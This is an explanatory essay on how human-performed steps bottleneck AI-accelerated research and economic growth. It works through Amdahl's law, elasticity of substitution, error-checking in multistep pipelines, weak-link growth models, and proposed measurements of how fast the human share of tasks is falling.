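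People relayed information in the other direction, and they had to buy and prepare any new reagent that GPT-5 specified. They also made the lysate by growing bacteria, washing and freezing the cells, breaking them open, and spinning out the debris twice.

Software could probably take over much of the ordering, since agents in other industries already compare suppliers and draft purchase orders. It would have an advantage over a shop's ordering system because a laboratory's future demand depends on experiments it has already planned. Each of Ginkgo's plates needed about 1.9 mL of lysate, so Step 4 used about 120 mL in 62 plates and Step 5 about 245 mL in 128. A forecast based on Step 4 would have been about half of what Step 5 needed, but the right amount could be calculated from the plan for Step 5 before anyone ran a plate. Sharing such plans with suppliers could reduce their uncertainty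 too, much as sharing data on customer demand reduces the bullwhip effect.

Ordering supplies automatically still leaves physical work to do. Each of Ginkgo's test plates needed its own plate of source chemicals, so running 480 of them used at least 960 plates that someone had to load, remove and throw away. Software could count how often a valve opens and order a replacement before the valve fails, but a person or a very capable robot would have to install it.

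Sharing a laboratory can spread this work over more experiments. The AI Science Foundry at Carnegie Mellon University, described in *The convergent laboratory*, has more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet of robotic laboratory space. Many researchers could share one storeroom and one maintenance team. But even if each instrument needed attention only once every 80 days, the team would still have to attend to about one a day.

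## How much the steps left to people slow the whole

If a laboratory's machines stand idle until a technician makes her daily visit, her schedule limits how fast the research goes, even though she does only a small part of the work. Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of limit, and economists have used the same idea to predict how much AI could speed up research and economic growth.

### Amdahl's law

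In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a calculation leaves the rest as slow as before. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a materials project takes 100 days, and machines can take over steps that account for 80 of them. If the machines are 100 times as fast as people, those 80 days shrink to 0.8. The project then takes 20.8 days, so it is 4.8 times as fast. Even if the machines took no time at all, the other 20 days would remain, and the project could never be more than five times as fast.

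The share p is a share of time, so automating many short steps may achieve little. For the lung drug rentosertib, the early, AI-assisted work took 18 months of a planned total of nearly eleven years. If machines had done it overnight, the whole process would have been only about 16% faster. C.H. Robinson's agents save up to 20 minutes on a freight quote, but a load that then spends two days on the road arrives less than 1% sooner.

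A laboratory can overlap its projects, so that robots run one experiment while a chemist interprets another. But if one team needs 20 days for its part of each project, the laboratory will finish a project every 20 days, no matter how many robots it has.

### The economists' version

Economists describe the same limit with a production function, a formula for how much output results from the work done on each task. If Yᵢ is the amount of task i and αᵢ is its weight, with weights that add up to 1, a common version is

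Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is close to zero, extra work on one task is almost useless without more of the others, like extra wheels in a car factory that has run out of engines.

If σ is one half, the formula becomes

1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ.

If every Yᵢ starts at 1 and machines multiply a share p of them by s, then 1/Y = (1 − p) + p/s, which is Amdahl's law. With p = 0.8, Y again approaches five as s grows.

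For any σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the limit as

(1/(1 − p))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where p is the automated tasks' share of total cost. This assumes that the amount of work on the remaining tasks stays the same. But a laboratory that no longer has to pay for 80% of its work can spend the money on the rest. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out what happens when research budgets move in this way. In the example of the materials project, five times as much money would go to the remaining steps. If they then went five times as fast, the last 20 days would shrink to four, and the project would be 25 times as fast as at the start.

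The table shows the largest possible speed-up when machines make 80% of the work free and instant.

| Elasticity of substitution | Other work stays the same | Budget moves to the other work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 125 | 625 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

There is therefore a strong case against treating Amdahl's limit as final, since people can move to the remaining steps. Benjamin Jones considers research in which machines account for a third of spending and σ is one half. If machines became infinitely productive and also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do, progress could be up to four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it could be up to 225 times as fast. Even infinitely productive machines would have to take over slightly more than half of those tasks to make progress ten times as fast.

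Adding people, or moving them from automated tasks, speeds up some of the remaining steps more than others. A laboratory can hire more technicians to load plates, but hiring five times as many doctors wouldn't shorten a year-long treatment to ten weeks. A chemist who no longer has to pipette may not be good at choosing research problems.

### Errors over twenty steps

These formulas assume that the automated steps work. If 20 independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, only 36% of runs finish without help. At 99% per step, 82% do. For 90% of runs to finish without help, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

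Detecting and repairing errors can help as much as preventing them. Suppose the system checks every step and repeats it until it passes. If a step succeeds with probability q and the check catches a share d of failures, the step eventually comes out right with probability

q / (1 − (1 − q)d).

With q at 95%, the results for 20 steps are:

| Share of failures the check catches | Runs that finish with no errors |
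|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

The repeats add little work, since a system with the 90% check performs each step about 1.05 times on average. It also does better than a system that succeeds at 99% of steps but never checks them.

The calculation assumes that the check never rejects good work, that a failure ruins nothing, and that every repeat has the same chance of success. Real systems often break these assumptions. A robot can't repeat a step with a sample it has spilled. METR's agent failed some tasks on every attempt, so more attempts would not have helped. In supply chains the errors aren't independent, because agent bullwhip makes differences between runs grow from one company to the next.

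Benjamin Jones expects that research sensitive to mistakes will need extra verification, which people or AI could do. AI that can check its own work may therefore be critical for automating more research. Automated checks can fail, as when A-Lab's software passed powders it had misidentified.

When a machine detects a failure but can't repair it, a person has to step in. Suppose a process has 20 steps that take an hour each, and each step has a 1% chance of needing a person, who takes ten hours to arrive. The average run then takes 22 hours, including two hours of waiting. If the machines become 100 times as fast, their 20 hours shrink to 12 minutes, but the average wait is still two hours, so the whole process is only ten times as fast. Halving the number of calls for help would then cut the average run from 2.2 hours to 1.2, while even infinitely fast machines would save only another 12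 minutes.

### The weak-link argument

Economists call a task that limits the whole a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after the failure of a rubber seal, called an O-ring, that millions of other parts could not make up for.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They started from an older observation that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth may therefore depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

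Jones and Tonetti turn this into a forecast with three main premises: every task is essential, and σ is well below 1; machines get better at their tasks faster than people do; and machines gradually take over the remaining human tasks, starting with those where they have the greatest advantage.

They set σ at 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily have replaced other kinds of work, that share would probably have risen.

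One study used ChatGPT's Deep Research to list essential tasks in several industries and estimate when each was automated. By its estimates, the automated share for American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. The study calculates that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would have been lost.

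This estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. In the baseline, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation were only half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

The same model implies that highly capable AI could have modest effects if it did only part of the work. With σ at 0.3, total output would rise by less than 20% if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy.

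Over time, though, automation also speeds up research, which leads to further automation. Jones and Tonetti simulate this feedback in two ways. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. (An infinite income is impossible, so the model must break down before then, but the result indicates that growth would keep accelerating.)

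Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth can't accelerate greatly until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI models' weak results on *TASTE*, a test of choosing research proposals, suggest that making these choices is still a constraint, though companies are trying to automate it.

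### Automating the remaining steps

Critics of the weak-link forecasts often accept that bottlenecks exist but expect them to disappear sooner. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take production bottlenecks.

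*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model of AI research in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as technology improves. A 1% improvement in technology reduces that share by μ%, so the share shrinks faster when μ is higher. If μ is 0.5, technology has to become four times as good to halve the share, and 16 times as good as at the start to cut it to a quarter. The model covers only the human bottleneck and leaves out whether a shortage of computing power for experiments or training could stop progress.

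*GATE* (2025) describes the research group Epoch AI's model of the wider economy. In the model, investment pays for the computing power to train and run more capable AI. The AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surges more easily in the model than expected.

The model's key assumption is that more computing power will keep making it possible to automate more tasks, including those that earlier systems couldn't do. This seems reasonable for writing software, but doubtful for a step that needs a better robot hand or a regulator's approval. Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, praised the framework but called its assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of AI models controversial.

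*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy, with no steps left to people, could double its output roughly every year. Binder explains the method in Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how quickly an economy could copy all its machines and factories if labour were free. For example, if $100 billion of equipment could make another $100 billion of equipment a year after replacing whatever wore out, the stock would double in a year.

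Free labour is a very strong assumption, because it means AI and robots already do all the work, including mining, construction and repairs. The estimate therefore can't show whether or when people will become unnecessary. It also doesn't contradict the weak-link model, in which growth explodes too once machines do everything. The two sides disagree much more about the effect of the last few human tasks than about a fully automated economy.

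### Cheaper experiments and fewer of them

Optimists can also argue that cheap experiments will replace scarce judgement. Suppose one in five experiments chosen by an expert succeeds, but only one in 50 chosen by software. The software then needs ten times as many experiments for each success. That could be good value for Ginkgo's small protein reactions, whose ingredients cost about $10 for a plate of 384, but it would be far too expensive for clinical trials. So the elasticity of substitution between experiments and judgement probably varies between fields and between stages of one project.

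Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, are less optimistic. They treat AI as a way to search large numbers of combinations, which makes scientists more productive without fully automating their work. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides the search into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing them. Human judgement remains central, although AI may help much more with some stages than with others.

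AI companies can add computing power much faster than skilled staff. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses two models to estimate how easily computing power and research labour can replace each other in AI research, and the results are opposite. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. The second model allows for experiments growing along with the largest AI models, and its estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, is about zero. In that case, extra researchers, human or artificial, would achieve little without more computing power.

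Better design could reduce the number of large experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that researchers could extrapolate better from small experiments, make each one cheaper, or choose approaches that need less computing. Self-driving laboratories already make similar savings, with a median acceleration factor of 6. But Amdahl's law applies to these savings too. If experiments take half of a project's time and their number falls to a sixth, the whole project becomes only 1.7 times as fast.

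### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The share of steps that machines can do is the easiest of the disputed quantities to measure, provided researchers weight each step by its time or cost. Benjamin Jones suggests using benchmarks such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI system in the 2025 study could do 21% of the work. A laboratory could list the steps in its own projects in a similar way and record the hours people and machines spend on each, including time spent waiting for help.

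The ease of substitution is harder to measure. Benjamin Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that implies a σ of about one half in the median field. But that study compared different combinations of people, so σ could be higher or lower when machines replace them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests randomly giving AI research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone barely helped but doubling both doubled progress, the two would be poor substitutes.

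Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI improves AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Such acceleration would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The recent increase is about 9% per point, based on Anthropic staff reporting that AI made them four times as productive after a gain of 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

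That suggests AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, so the true figure is probably even lower, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. They also have almost no data on how much AI companies spend running models for their own research, which affects the calculation.

How fast human intervention falls may be the most informative measurement. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by people in American private business has fallen by about 1.7% a year, halving roughly every 41 years. In the computer industry it has fallen by 4.2% a year, halving about every 17 years. If AI is a break with the past, the share should fall much faster than that.

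For a single laboratory, the equivalent measure is human hours per completed project. If the steps that people do fall from 20% of the original time to 10%, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law rises from fivefold to tenfold, and each further halving doubles it. If those steps level off at 5%, the speedup can't exceed twentyfold, however fast the machines become.

National growth figures would reveal much too late whether people will always have to do some tasks. In the historical scenario that Jones and Tonetti simulate, growth in an economy where people must always do 3% of tasks is indistinguishable for about 75 years from growth in one where machines eventually do everything. Researchers could use records of who stepped in, how often and for how long to tell within a few years whether the human share is still falling.
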